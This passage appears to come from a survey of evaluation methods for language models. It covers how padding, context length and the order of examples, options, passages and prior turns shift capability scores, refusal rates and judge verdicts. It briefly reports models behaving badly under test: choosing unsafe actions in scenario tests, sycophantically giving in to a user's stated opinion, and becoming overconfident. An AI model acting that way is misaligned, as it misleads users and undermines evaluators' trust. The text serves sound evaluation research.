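The accuracy ranges for neutral text cover all three kinds of filler, and the probabilities are for random numbers. With random numbers as filler, masking lowered accuracy by 46 points, while leaving the same text visible did not lower it. A masked prompt is therefore a poor substitute for an ordinary long one. Liu attributes the drop to the long gap that masking leaves in the position numbers, a kind of gap that does not occur in training.

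One of Du and colleagues' results fits this explanation. On the programming task, Llama lost 50.0 points with masked filler but only 19.4 with visible whitespace. If length were the only cause, masking the filler shouldn't have increased the loss.

Liu's competing statements lowered scores the most, and most of that drop came from statements that gave a different code for the same noun, such as a second code for the river. In prompts of up to about 2,000 tokens, the five models tested scored 97% to 100% when there was no such statement and 25% to 52% when there was at least one. The number of statements of the same form about other nouns explained almost none of the variation in scores.

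A rival statement looks exactly like the evidence, so the prompt contains two codes for the river and no reason to prefer either. Such a statement isn't irrelevant by the standard of a construct-preserving edit, because it leaves the question without a single correct answer. Part of the loss is therefore due to the ambiguous question, and evaluators should keep such statements out of padding meant to be irrelevant.

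Attention predicted the losses much better than length did. Across 126,473 trials, the logarithm of 1/a* explained 35% to 58% of the variation in loss, depending on the model, while the logarithm of length explained 2% to 8%. Liu measured attention without altering it, so this doesn't prove that the drop in attention caused the errors.

The best evidence for an effect of length comes from prompts padded with whitespace. When Du and colleagues put the whitespace before the facts, so that nothing separated the facts from the question, accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral. Distance from the question can't explain that drop. When Liu tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on MMLU with 4,096 tokens, the model scored 59.1% with no filler, 57.5% with visible neutral text, 53.9% with masked text and 36.0% with whitespace. At 2,048 tokens, whitespace had no such effect.

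Liu takes this as a sign that some forms of length can hurt reasoning. However, performance fell by only 1.6 points with readable text of the same length, so the number of tokens can't account for the 23-point drop with whitespace. Thousands of blank tokens in a row are probably a strange input.

Length itself may still have an effect in some models. In Zhang, Huang and colleagues' study, Qwen 2.5-7B did 30 points worse in the middle of 64,000 tokens of unrelated prose than at the end, compared with 4 points worse at 8,000 tokens. For three of the other four models tested with this prose, the gap stayed within 4 points at every length. Gao and colleagues report that most of the benefit of filtering out misleading documents came from shortening the prompt. They also report that removing the misleading documents helped substantially only when almost none were left.

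Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, kept the length nearly fixed in a test with real passages. One passage contained the answer, and the other 19 were the ones a keyword search ranked highest for the question. These 19 cut the exact-match score of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, from 52.5% to 24.5%. Replacing 15 of them with less similar passages from the same collection raised the score only to 30.5%. Competition clearly played a part, but the score was still 22 points below the original 52.5%. Length could explain some of that gap, as could the four close competitors left in the prompt, since the first few do the most harm.

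Liu's evidence covers a narrow range. The models had at most about 3 billion parameters, except for a 7-billion-parameter model in the repeat of Du and colleagues' masking test, and the main results come from a single artificial retrieval task. Every competing prompt of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one rival, so the experiment can't show what effect similar but non-contradictory statements have at those lengths. On MMLU, Liu did not test visible neutral text beyond about 4,000 tokens, so the cause of the losses at 30,000 masked tokens is still unclear.

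The size of any length effect in current large models is also uncertain. Even in 2025, the scores of the commercial models that Du and colleagues tested mostly fell less than those of the small open models. With 30,000 whitespace tokens added, GPT-4o lost 1.0 point on MMLU, and Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on the mathematics problems.

### Using a visible neutral control

Liu recommends that any claim about length come with a visible neutral control, a comparison prompt of the same length filled with harmless, readable text that the model can attend to. This lets the evaluator vary length and content separately. For each item, the evaluator writes a prompt with no padding, then short and long versions with the neutral text and with the padding under study. The evaluator keeps the item's position, the system prompt and the sampling settings the same throughout.

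Suppose a model gives these refusal rates on a set of harmful requests:

| Padding | 1,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral prose | 89% | 86% |
| Prose on a related topic | 84% | 70% |

With no padding, the model refuses 90%. An evaluator who tested only the long related prose would see a 20-point fall and might blame the length. In the neutral column, 16,000 tokens of ordinary text account for only 4 of those points. The topic accounts for the other 16, compared with 5 in the short prompt. Testing length and topic separately could miss this interaction.

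Neutral text should be fluent and free of anything relevant to the item, and several passages are better than one. It should also have the same format as the padding under study, because placing one in the system prompt and the other in a user message would introduce a second difference. Repantis and colleagues likewise preferred real passages to artificial filler so that both of their conditions consisted of natural text.

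The neutral filler used as a control can itself lower accuracy. One of Liu's five models, OLMo-2-1B, fell to 91% accuracy with only 2,048 tokens of it. Evaluators use the control to measure such losses so that they don't attribute them to the content of the other padding.

The same care applies when an evaluator studies length by shortening a prompt. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared cutting only the irrelevant text with cutting out the middle of the prompt regardless of content. On a test of reasoning over long documents, removing irrelevant text raised the scores of Claude Haiku 4.5 by 8.3 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 10.4, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were already near the maximum and barely changed. These gains don't settle whether length or competing text lowers scores, because removing irrelevant text reduces both. An evaluator learns even less about length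 from cutting out the middle, since the result depends mainly on how often the cut removes the answer.

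## Measuring the effect of irrelevant passages on capability scores

Padding a test with irrelevant passages can make some questions harder and others easier. These effects can cancel out, so padding may not be harmless even if the padded and unpadded versions produce the same average score. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang looked for this in *The Illusion of Robustness*, their study with pseudo-words, by measuring how padding changed each model's success rate on each question.

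The researchers used four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro and GPQA are multiple-choice tests, while SimpleQA (short factual questions) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) need written answers. The researchers removed questions that might trigger the model providers' abuse policies, including some on biosafety and cybersecurity, so the results don't directly cover the dangerous knowledge that safety evaluators often test. They then sampled 500 questions from each benchmark except GPQA, which had only 190 left.

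Eight models each answered every question 20 times without padding and 20 times with it, twice after each of ten 10,000-token passages. This produced 67,600 replies per model. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, graded the replies against the answer key.

### INS and WTD

Let s_i0 be the model's success rate on item i without padding, and s_ij its success rate after passage j. With M passages and N items,

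Δ_i = (average of s_ij over the M passages) − s_i0

average change = average of Δ_i over the N items

INS = average of |Δ_i| over the N items

WTD = −(average of Δ_i over the worst K% of items)

INS stands for instability and WTD for worst-tail degradation. Zhang and colleagues set K at 10, so WTD is the average drop across the 10% of items that padding harmed most.

Suppose a model's accuracy on ten items changes by +0.5, +0.1, 0 (six times), −0.1 and −0.5. The average change is 0, so the benchmark score stays the same. INS is (0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.5) / 10 = 0.12, or 12 percentage points. The worst tenth is a single item, so WTD is 0.5. Accuracy on that item might have fallen from 80% to 30%.

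The average change shows whether padding mostly helps or harms, which INS alone does not. INS is gains plus losses, and the average change is gains minus losses, so losses equal (INS − average change) / 2. In the example, gains and losses are 0.06 each.

Both measures average over the passages before comparing the result with the unpadded prompt, so INS can miss large effects of individual passages. For example, if five passages raise an item from 50% to 100% and the other five lower it to 0%, Δ_i is 0 and the item appears stable. With two attempts per passage, Zhang and colleagues had too little data to measure the effect of a single passage on a single item.

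### The noise floor

Even if padding has no effect, INS and WTD will be above zero because the success rates come from a limited number of attempts. If a model answers an item correctly half the time with or without padding, it might succeed in 12 of 20 attempts without padding and 9 of 20 with it, an apparent change of −0.15. The standard deviation of this difference is √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 20) = 0.158, and its average absolute size is about 0.13. A test of such items would show an INS of about 13 points by chance alone.

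WTD would be about 28 points on the same test, because it selects the items with the unluckiest results. A measure's noise floor is the value it would show from random sampling alone. The floor is lower for items that the model nearly always gets right or wrong. For example, at a success rate of 95%, the average absolute difference is about 0.05. The evaluator therefore has to estimate the floor separately for each model and test.

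Zhang and colleagues did this with a bootstrap, which creates artificial experiments by resampling real data:

1. For each item, take the 20 results from the unpadded prompt.
2. Draw from them at random, with replacement, to make one artificial unpadded group and ten artificial padded groups.
3. Calculate INS and WTD. Every result came from the unpadded prompt, so any apparent effect of padding is due to chance.
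4. Repeat this 1,000 times, average the results, and subtract the averages from the observed INS and WTD.

Subtracting the floor can reduce the WTD substantially. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, the observed WTD was 20.6 points and the floor was 10.6, which left 10.0. On Humanity's Last Exam, the floor accounted for 12.6 of the 16.9 points observed.

Subtracting the floor can remove too much when padding has a real effect. Suppose padding raises an item's success rate from 50% to 100%. Random variation then makes the measured change larger than 0.5 about as often as smaller, so it adds nothing on average, but the correction still subtracts about 0.13. The floor can also be too low, because a model with a true success rate of 95% has a 36% chance of answering correctly in all 20 attempts, and resampling those results would show no noise. Zhang and colleagues say the corrected figures are biased estimates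 of the effect of padding.

They also estimated WTD by splitting the attempts into halves, using one half to choose the worst tenth of items and the other to measure how far those items had dropped, so bad luck in the first half couldn't exaggerate the measured drop. This gave a higher WTD than the bootstrap correction in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark. For Mistral-Large-3 on GPQA, it gave 61.7 points instead of 53.2, though the worst tenth contained only 19 items and the 95% interval ran from 40.0 to 74.8. Even the split-sample figures are probably somewhat low, since a ranking based on noisy data misses some of the items that padding harmed most.

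### Small average changes and large changes on individual items

In 21 of the 32 combinations, padding changed the average score by less than one point. Only three changes were larger than 3 points: a rise of 8.5 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on GPQA, and falls of 5.9 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SimpleQA and 3.6 for Mistral-Large-3 on MMLU-Pro. The table shows selected results, with INS and WTD after the bootstrap correction.

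| Model and benchmark | Score without padding (%) | Average change (points) | INS (points) | WTD (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4.1, MMLU-Pro | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Mistral-Large-3, MMLU-Pro | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA | 57.2 | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, SimpleQA | 41.8 | −5.9 | 6.9 | 27.4 |
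| Mistral-Large-3, SimpleQA | 28.7 | −1.8 | 9.6 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4.1, Humanity's Last Exam | 3.8 | −0.2 | 1.0 | 5.4 |

Adding irrelevant passages didn't change GPT-4.1's average on MMLU-Pro, but its success rate on the worst tenth of the questions fell by about 20 points. The tenth of MMLU-Pro questions that improved most and the tenth that worsened most together made up 88.3% of the total absolute change.

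Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the largest INS in the study, 13.6 points on GPQA, although padding mostly helped it. Its INS before the noise correction was 16.4 and its average change was +8.5, which means roughly 12 points of gains and 4 of losses.

A low INS doesn't always mean a model is robust. GPT-4.1 answered only 3.8% of Humanity's Last Exam correctly, so its score could not fall much.

GPT-5.4 worked out 22 / 2 + 9 correctly without padding, but after a passage of pseudo-words it added 11 and 9 to get 19. Padding helped on another question, which asked which of several vowels lacks a vertical axis of symmetry. The model chose Z without padding and E, the correct answer, with it. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 classify the errors on questions where GPT-5.4's success rate had changed by more than 20 points. Calculation mistakes made up 61.6% of the new errors on MMLU-Pro, and false facts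 made up 96.0% of those on SimpleQA.

### Earlier evidence that distraction lowers scores

Earlier studies mainly found that irrelevant text lowered accuracy. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that adding one irrelevant sentence to school mathematics problems lowered an early OpenAI model's accuracy from 95.0% to 72.4%. *Same Task, More Tokens* (Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg, 2024) reports that padding simple true-or-false questions to 3,000 tokens lowered the average accuracy of five models from 92% to 68%. Both teams chose questions that models could usually answer, which left little room for gains. That can't explain all the losses, because with a weaker prompting method, the model in the 2023 study solved only 44% of the original problems and still fell to 29% with the irrelevant sentences added. Newer models and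 harder questions have since made it easier to see that padding can also turn wrong answers into right ones.

Researchers still find that irrelevant context lowers performance. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) added controlled distractions to mathematics problems, and models made more mistakes both in choosing their steps and in arithmetic.

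But scores rose when Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, put a long row of characters such as slashes before mathematics questions. All six models improved, by 0.3 to 2.6 points on one test and 0.2 to 5.2 on another. Zhang and colleagues describe the number of characters as carefully tuned, so part of the gain may come from choosing the length that happened to score best.

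Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, required models to answer mathematics problems immediately, without written reasoning. When the numbers from 1 to 300 followed each problem, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 45% to 51%. On a set of arithmetic problems, appending the numbers from 1 to 100 raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 43.2% to 56.8% but lowered Gemini 3 Pro's from 53.2% to 31.8%. This filler came after the problem, and the prompt told the models that it was meant as extra space to work. It may therefore affect scores quite differently from an unrelated passage before a question.

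Padding can also push models towards one answer. Models in Levy and colleagues' tests answered "false" more often as prompts grew longer. In tests of models that answer questions about images, *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) reports that irrelevant text usually lowered the share of "yes" answers. A shift towards "no" lowers the score if most correct answers are "yes" and can raise it if most are "no". On yes-or-no tests, evaluators should report how often the model gave each answer as well as its accuracy.

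Evaluators also need to count missing answers separately. When Du and colleagues put 30,000 whitespace tokens between the facts and the question, Claude 3.5's score on MMLU fell from 82.2% to 14.6%. Guessing among the four options would give about 25%, so the model probably often failed to give a usable answer.

### Which items change

Padding affects different questions in different models. The average correlation between two models' score changes on individual questions was 0.00 on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA. The models' lists of the MMLU-Pro questions where padding lowered scores most overlapped only slightly more than random lists would.

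Noisy measurements would also lower these correlations, so Zhang and colleagues checked the reliability of each model's results by splitting its attempts in half and comparing the changes in the two halves. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between halves averaged 0.73. At that reliability, a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would still have appeared as at least 0.22. An evaluator therefore can't use one model to find the fragile questions and then remove them from a test of another.

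Three judge models flagged questions that were ambiguous or left out necessary information, but these flags had no clear relation to how much GPT-5.4's answers changed with padding. The model's success rate tended to change more on questions that it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong without padding, though it could rise or fall. This correlation was 0.66 when both quantities came from the same attempts but 0.21 when they came from separate attempts, so most of the apparent relationship came from shared noise. Evaluators with a limited budget could still use extra attempts on the questions with mixed results.

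Different kinds of padding affected some of the same questions. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by any two kinds had an average correlation of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA. Of the four kinds, pseudo-words produced the highest WTD on MMLU-Pro but the lowest on SimpleQA, so an evaluator can't assume that pseudo-words are the worst case.

Ten tokens of pseudo-words were enough to produce measurable INS and WTD on MMLU-Pro. GPT-5.4's WTD kept growing up to 10,000 tokens, while GPT-5.5's levelled off after 100. Ten tokens and 10,000 tokens mostly affected different questions, with correlations of 0.08 for GPT-5.4 and 0.24 for GPT-5.5.

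The ten-token result might come from the extra user message that held the pseudo-words rather than from the pseudo-words themselves. A visible neutral control would help separate the two explanations.

### Models that reason before answering

For the main results, six of the eight models ran with reasoning off. Reasoning can't be turned off in the other two, gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so they ran at the lowest setting. Someone who plans to use a model with reasoning on should measure its INS and WTD at that setting.

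Reasoning usually helped. On MMLU-Pro, moving GPT-5.4 from no reasoning to low effort sharply reduced both measures, but moving from medium to high did not reduce WTD further. GPT-4.1 has no reasoning mode, so the researchers asked it to think step by step. Its WTD fell from 19.7 to 6.4 points on MMLU-Pro and from 22.7 to 3.7 on GPQA. On SimpleQA, which mainly tests factual recall, it fell only from 11.8 to 7.6.

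Padding can also shorten a model's reasoning, as happened when gpt-oss-120b answered GPQA questions padded with Shakespeare's plays. Rodionov and colleagues also gave five reasoning models 400 olympiad mathematics problems, with and without 64,000 tokens of the plays.

| Model | Accuracy without padding | Accuracy with padding | Reasoning tokens without padding | Reasoning tokens with padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
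| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |

All five models reasoned less and scored lower, although Gemini 3 Flash's drop of 2.5 points could be due to chance. In further runs with two of the models on 30 of the problems, most of the loss was on medium and hard problems. A test of easy questions could therefore miss the loss.

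Shorter reasoning doesn't always lower accuracy much. When an unrelated question and answer came before each GPQA question, Gemini 3 Flash used 74% fewer reasoning tokens, but its accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%.

Padding also made models more confident. Rodionov and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B to rate its confidence in solutions it had written without padding. It gave the highest rating to 62.0% of them when the rating prompt had no padding, and to 90.4% of the same solutions when the prompt included 16,000 tokens of padding.

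Asking for more effort did little to restore the lost reasoning. Even when told to reason as thoroughly as possible, gpt-oss-120b used 51% fewer tokens on padded olympiad problems than on unpadded ones. The researchers also added "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of reasoning that Gemma 4 had produced with padding in the prompt. Its accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% when the plays used as padding stayed in the prompt, and to 71.8% when they were removed.

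These results are compatible with the benefit of reasoning that Zhang and colleagues found, because the padding and questions were different. In Zhang and colleagues' MMLU-Pro test, gpt-oss-120b at its highest reasoning setting also reasoned less with padding, using an average of 1,631 tokens after pseudo-words and 2,041 without them, but its accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. GPT-5.4 at high effort reasoned slightly more with padding.

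*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) found larger average losses in reasoning models after adding random documents, random conversations or misleading passages to 11 datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on GPQA fell from 84.4% to 72.0% with either random documents or random conversations. Accuracy also declined as models reasoned for longer on these prompts. Longer reasoning may give a model more chances to use misleading material, and pseudo-words contain none.

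Lee and colleagues combined the 11 scores with a harmonic mean, which gives great weight to very low scores, so the overall losses in this study need careful interpretation. With random documents, the combined score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model, fell by 64.2%, while an ordinary average of the same scores fell by about 25%. Much of the difference comes from one customer-service test on which the model scored 10.2% without padding and 1.7% with it.

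### Changes during training

Training that improves a model's scores can also make it more sensitive to padding. Companies usually train a base model on large amounts of text, then post-train it to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. Zhang and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of two open models on MMLU with 1,000 tokens of padding.

| Model | Accuracy, base → post-trained | INS, base → post-trained | WTD, base → post-trained |
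|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.5% → 73.8% | 3.7 → 6.3 | 13.7 → 21.3 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 58.5% → 78.5% | 6.7 → 8.4 | 24.5 → 40.7 |

The same thing happened in Olmo-3-7B, whose developers published versions from many stages of training. Instability grew as the model learned from ordinary text. It then rose substantially during supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example replies, while accuracy changed only modestly. It rose again when the developers trained the model on preferences between replies.

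These figures aren't directly comparable with the main results. For these models, the researchers recorded the probability given to the correct option instead of sampling written answers, so the figures need no correction for sampling noise. Post-training may also make a model put nearly all its probability on one option. If padding then changes the model's choice, the measured change is close to 100 points, whereas a less certain model would show a smaller change. Part of the rise in INS could therefore reflect greater confidence rather than more frequent changes of answer.

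## Checking the effect of order

An evaluator can change a model's score just by reordering the same material. Four kinds of order matter in most tests.

| What to reorder | How to test it | What a fixed order can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | Run the same questions with several orders of the same examples | A score that depends on one lucky or unlucky prompt |
| Answer options | Rotate the options so that each appears in every position | A preference for a letter or position |
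| Documents or passages | Shuffle them, and move the one with the answer through every position | Evidence that the model misses in some positions |
| Earlier test questions | Ask each question in a new conversation, then again after other questions | The influence of one reply on the next |

Reordering is usually construct-preserving because the correct answer stays the same. There are exceptions, such as a log whose events happened in sequence.

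Nearly all the evidence on the effect of order comes from capability and retrieval tests. The safety evidence consists of a few results on the order of answer options, from tests of bias, sycophancy and unsafe choices, and one result on refusals, from small open models.

### Worked examples

Many tests put a few solved examples before the real question to show the model the task and the answer format. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested the small open model Qwen3-8B on 1,000 MMLU questions, putting the same five examples before each question and changing only their order.

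| Order of the examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A B C D E | 35.8% |
| D C B E A | 48.0% |
| D E A B C | 51.0% |
| E C D A B | 68.9% |
| E B D A C | 69.8% |

With 1,000 questions, the standard error of each score is at most 1.6 points, so chance can't explain a range of 34 points. The lowest score came from keeping the examples in the source's order, which an evaluator would probably have done by default.

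The sweep covers one model, one set of examples and five orders, so it can't show how large the effect usually is. It also can't show which feature of the order mattered, because the two best orders both put E first, D third and A fourth, and the other three did none of these. The scoring method may have contributed too. In another of Verma's experiments, a Qwen model scored 75% to 77% under three scoring methods but 21.1% under a fourth, which looked for the answer letter in the wrong place.

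The typical effect is probably much smaller. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared reordering the examples with changing the examples themselves. The study tested 15 models, using ten sets of examples for each task and ten orders of each set. Accuracy had an average standard deviation of 1.97 points across orders of the same examples, and 2.25 points across different examples in the same order. Changing the examples therefore caused only about 14% more variation than reordering them. For GPT-5 Nano, reordering caused more variation than changing the examples (2.34 points against 1.98).

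On MMLU, the standard deviation across orders was 1.72 points. Verma's five scores have a standard deviation of 14.5, more than eight times as large, so that sweep looks like an extreme case. Li and colleagues tested GPT-5 Nano and open models of up to 27 billion parameters, so neither study provides much evidence about the largest current models.

### Sampling from 120 orders

Five examples can appear in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. Running 1,000 questions in all of them would take 120,000 replies, so most evaluators will need a sample. A small random sample may put the same example first several times, which makes it hard to separate the example from its position. A Latin square avoids this by putting each example in each position exactly once:

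- A B C D E
- B C D E A
- C D E A B
- D E A B C
- E A B C D

The 120 orders divide into 24 squares of this kind, with no overlap. An evaluator can sample them as follows:

1. Shuffle the five examples and write down the resulting order.
2. Rotate it to get the other four orders in its square.
3. Shuffle again, skipping any order already used, and repeat until there are four squares.
4. Run every question in all 20 orders and average the scores.

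Each example then appears four times in each position. However, rotation keeps most neighbours together, so B directly follows A in four of the five orders above. If neighbours might affect the result, the evaluator can instead start with A B E C D and its reverse, D C E B A. Replacing every letter with the next one (and E with A), and doing this four times, gives ten orders including the original two. Each example appears twice in each position and directly follows every other example twice.

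The number of orders needed depends on how much the scores vary, and the same square-root rule applies as for repeated runs. With Verma's spread, five random orders would give a standard error of about 6.5 points and 20 orders about 3.2. With the MMLU spread that Li and colleagues found, five orders would give about 0.8. Giving each question its own random order estimates the average over all 120 orders in a single run, but it can't show which questions are sensitive to order.

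The average score over orders estimates how well the model does when nobody has tuned the order, and the best score shows how well it can do after someone has searched for a good one. In Verma's sweep, the average is 54.7% and the best is 69.8%. As with other changes of context, the figure to report depends on the claim. A company that has already settled on its prompt needs only the score for its own order.

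The best order's score is also partly due to luck. If order had no effect but each score had independent noise of 2 points, the best of 120 orders would still appear about 5 points above the average. The evaluator should therefore choose the order on one set of questions and report its score on another. Li and colleagues did this with 128 random orders. On classification tasks, the order chosen on the development questions was 99% as accurate on the test questions as the best order for those questions. But an order that worked best on one mathematics test did only about as well as an average order on another.

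### Answer options

Rotating four options gives four versions of a question, with each option appearing once in every position. When there are many options, an evaluator can use a sample of the possible orders. For questions with twelve options, *Maya a1* (2026) used six random orders, the same six for every question and model. Options such as "all of the above" need separate treatment, because moving them to the top can make the question meaningless.

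The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's chosen answer changes in at least one rotation. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (Hanna and Feng, 2026) measured it on 1,140 MMLU questions.

| Model | Accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1% | 54.7% |

More accurate models usually change their answers less often when the order changes, but a low flip rate doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a model can give the same wrong answer in every rotation.

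Counting how often a model picks each letter is not enough to measure order sensitivity. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, prove that, when every option appears equally often in each position,

standard deviation of the letters' shares = flip rate × positional skew

Positional skew is the standard deviation of the letters' shares among only the questions that flip. Questions that don't flip contribute equally to every letter, so the standard deviation across all questions is the flip rate times the positional skew. Two models could each pick A 40% of the time and B, C and D 20% each, a standard deviation of 0.087. One might flip on 20% of the questions and always pick A on those (0.20 × 0.433). The other might flip on 40% and pick A in 62.5% of its answers to them (0.40 × 0.217). Their letter counts are identical, but the second model's answers depend on order for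 twice as many questions.

The flip rate also limits how far the accuracy can differ between any two rotations, because a question that doesn't flip is either right in both or wrong in both.

Some flips are random, so evaluators should also rerun the test in the same order. *Medmarks* (2026) did this with a small medical test. Grok 4's highest and lowest scores differed by 11 points when the options were shuffled between runs and by 2 points when the order stayed the same. For GPT-5.1, the differences were 5 and 3 points, so most of its apparent order effect could be noise.

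Option order can also change safety scores. In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) asked models to choose among two safe and two unsafe actions in each of 100 scenarios. With a neutral system prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose an unsafe action 76% of the time in the original order but 47% across three reorderings, a 29-point difference that an evaluator using only the original order would have missed. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 48% to 42%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 stayed at or near zero.

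The effect was smaller in a Korean test of social bias, where the correct answer to an ambiguous question is "unknown". *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (Han, 2026) found that a safety-trained model chose "unknown" 92.6% of the time when that option came first and about 95% when it came second or third.

The direction of the order effect can vary within one model. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which tested whether models give in to a user's opinion, found mostly small order effects. The exception was gpt-5-mini, which moved up to 15.8 points towards the first-listed option when asked to restate its view openly, and up to 23.3 points towards the last-listed one in yes-or-no questions. Subtracting a fixed amount for position would therefore make some of gpt-5-mini's results worse.

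A fixed order can reverse the result of a comparison. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) compared two versions of a model, one trained further on truthful text and the other on misinformation. On a set of questions about moral scenarios, the difference between their scores ranged from −13.3 to +8.4 points across four orders.

Averaging accuracy over the rotations is also different from combining the model's answers before grading them. In the same study, the version trained on misinformation was 0.5 points ahead when the researchers averaged accuracy, but 2.5 points behind when they averaged each option's log probability and then chose one answer. Average accuracy describes a system that queries the model once per question. Accuracy on the combined answers should be reported only if people will query the model several times and combine the results.

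### Documents and passages

*The Order Effect* (Guan, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) asked two 2024 models to choose the most relevant passage for each of 19,690 search queries. Shuffling the passages lowered GPT-4o's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.49 to 0.45, and GPT-4o mini's from 0.48 to 0.43. When the researchers shuffled the answer options in MMLU, GPT-4o's score stayed at 0.83.

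The experiment used only one shuffle, so it doesn't show how much scores vary between orders. It also doesn't show why scores fell. If the dataset tends to list relevant passages early, the original order would give an unfair advantage to a model that favours early passages.

An evaluator can check whether order affects the result by putting the relevant passage in each position in turn and shuffling the others around it. Position can have a large effect, as it did for the mathematics problems placed in the middle of long prompts. The same design would suit a safety test in which one of ten files contains a warning that an agent should follow.

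### Earlier questions in the same conversation

If an evaluator asks many test questions in one conversation, each reply becomes part of the context for the next question. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) measured this carry-over in three small open models. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, the models refused 90% of requests that came directly after a refusal and 33% of those that came after a non-refusal. On Do-Not-Answer, another set of harmful requests, the gap between the two rates was 59 percentage points.

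Most of this gap may exist because the researchers put similar questions next to each other, rather than because of carry-over. A model is likely to treat similar requests alike even in separate conversations. When the researchers compared replies to the same question after different histories, the gap for Llama-3.1-8B was only about 17 points on SORRY-Bench and 5 on Do-Not-Answer. These figures are better evidence of carry-over, but they aren't directly comparable with the averages because they cover one model and only questions that had received both kinds of reply. The researchers left GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 out of the refusal tests because the providers' own filters could have affected the results.

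*When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) asked the same questions in the same order, either in one continuous conversation or with a new conversation for each question. This simple design also works for refusal tests. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested the model on the same problems with and without its earlier replies, which helps separate the effect of those replies from that of the user's messages.

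Starting a new conversation for every question is a sensible default because it prevents earlier exchanges from affecting later answers. If the claim being tested is about long conversations, the evaluator should keep the history but vary the question order, preferably so that each question follows every other question equally often. In a fixed order, a low refusal rate on one request may partly reflect the model's reply to the request before it.

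### Order in the scorer

Order can also affect a model that grades several replies or documents in one prompt. Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, write the score of each candidate as

score = average over all orders + order residual

where the residual is the part that changes when the candidates change places. They trained five versions of a scorer to rank search results. On nDCG@10, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well the top ten results are ranked, the five differed by at most 0.010. The researchers then kept only documents above a cutoff and compared the sets kept under different orders. The average overlap between two sets (the documents in both, divided by those in either) ranged from 0.66 for one scorer to 0.84 for another.

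Changing the order of replies in a safety test could change individual verdicts without changing the overall score. Suppose a judge flags replies 1, 2, 3 and 4 out of ten as harmful, but flags 1, 2, 3 and 5 after a reshuffle. The harmful rate is 40% both times, but only three of the five replies flagged in either order are flagged in both. Anyone who acts on individual verdicts would treat replies 4 and 5 differently depending on the order.

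A stronger scorer isn't necessarily more consistent. GPT-5.4 ranked documents better than all five trained scorers, but its overlap was 0.71. When it scored candidate responses to a prompt, its choice of preferred and rejected responses changed in 49% of comparisons between two orders. It gave nearly half of all pairs of candidates equal scores, and when the software broke ties by order in the prompt, the choice changed in 85% of comparisons. Evaluators therefore need a tie-breaking rule that doesn't depend on order.

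Averaging over ten orders raised the overlap of an untrained Qwen3-4B scorer from 0.44 to 0.71, but took ten times as much compute. Grading each reply in its own prompt removes this kind of order effect, but the judge can no longer compare replies.

Frohmann and colleagues studied search, question answering and response ranking, not judges of harmful content, so their figures may not apply to safety tests. If a judge grades replies in batches, evaluators can measure the effect of order by regrading a sample in ten different orders and counting how often each verdict changes.

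## Measuring the effect of padding on refusals and harmful task scores

A low score on a test of harmful tasks can mean either that the model refused or that it tried and failed. Padding can change how often the model refuses and how well it performs at the same time, so an evaluator has to measure the two separately to know which has changed.

### How AgentHarm scores an agent

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 harmful tasks in 11 categories, such as fraud and harassment. Each task requires an agent to use two to eight tools, such as a search engine or an email program. The tools are simulated, so the agent's actions have no effect outside the test.

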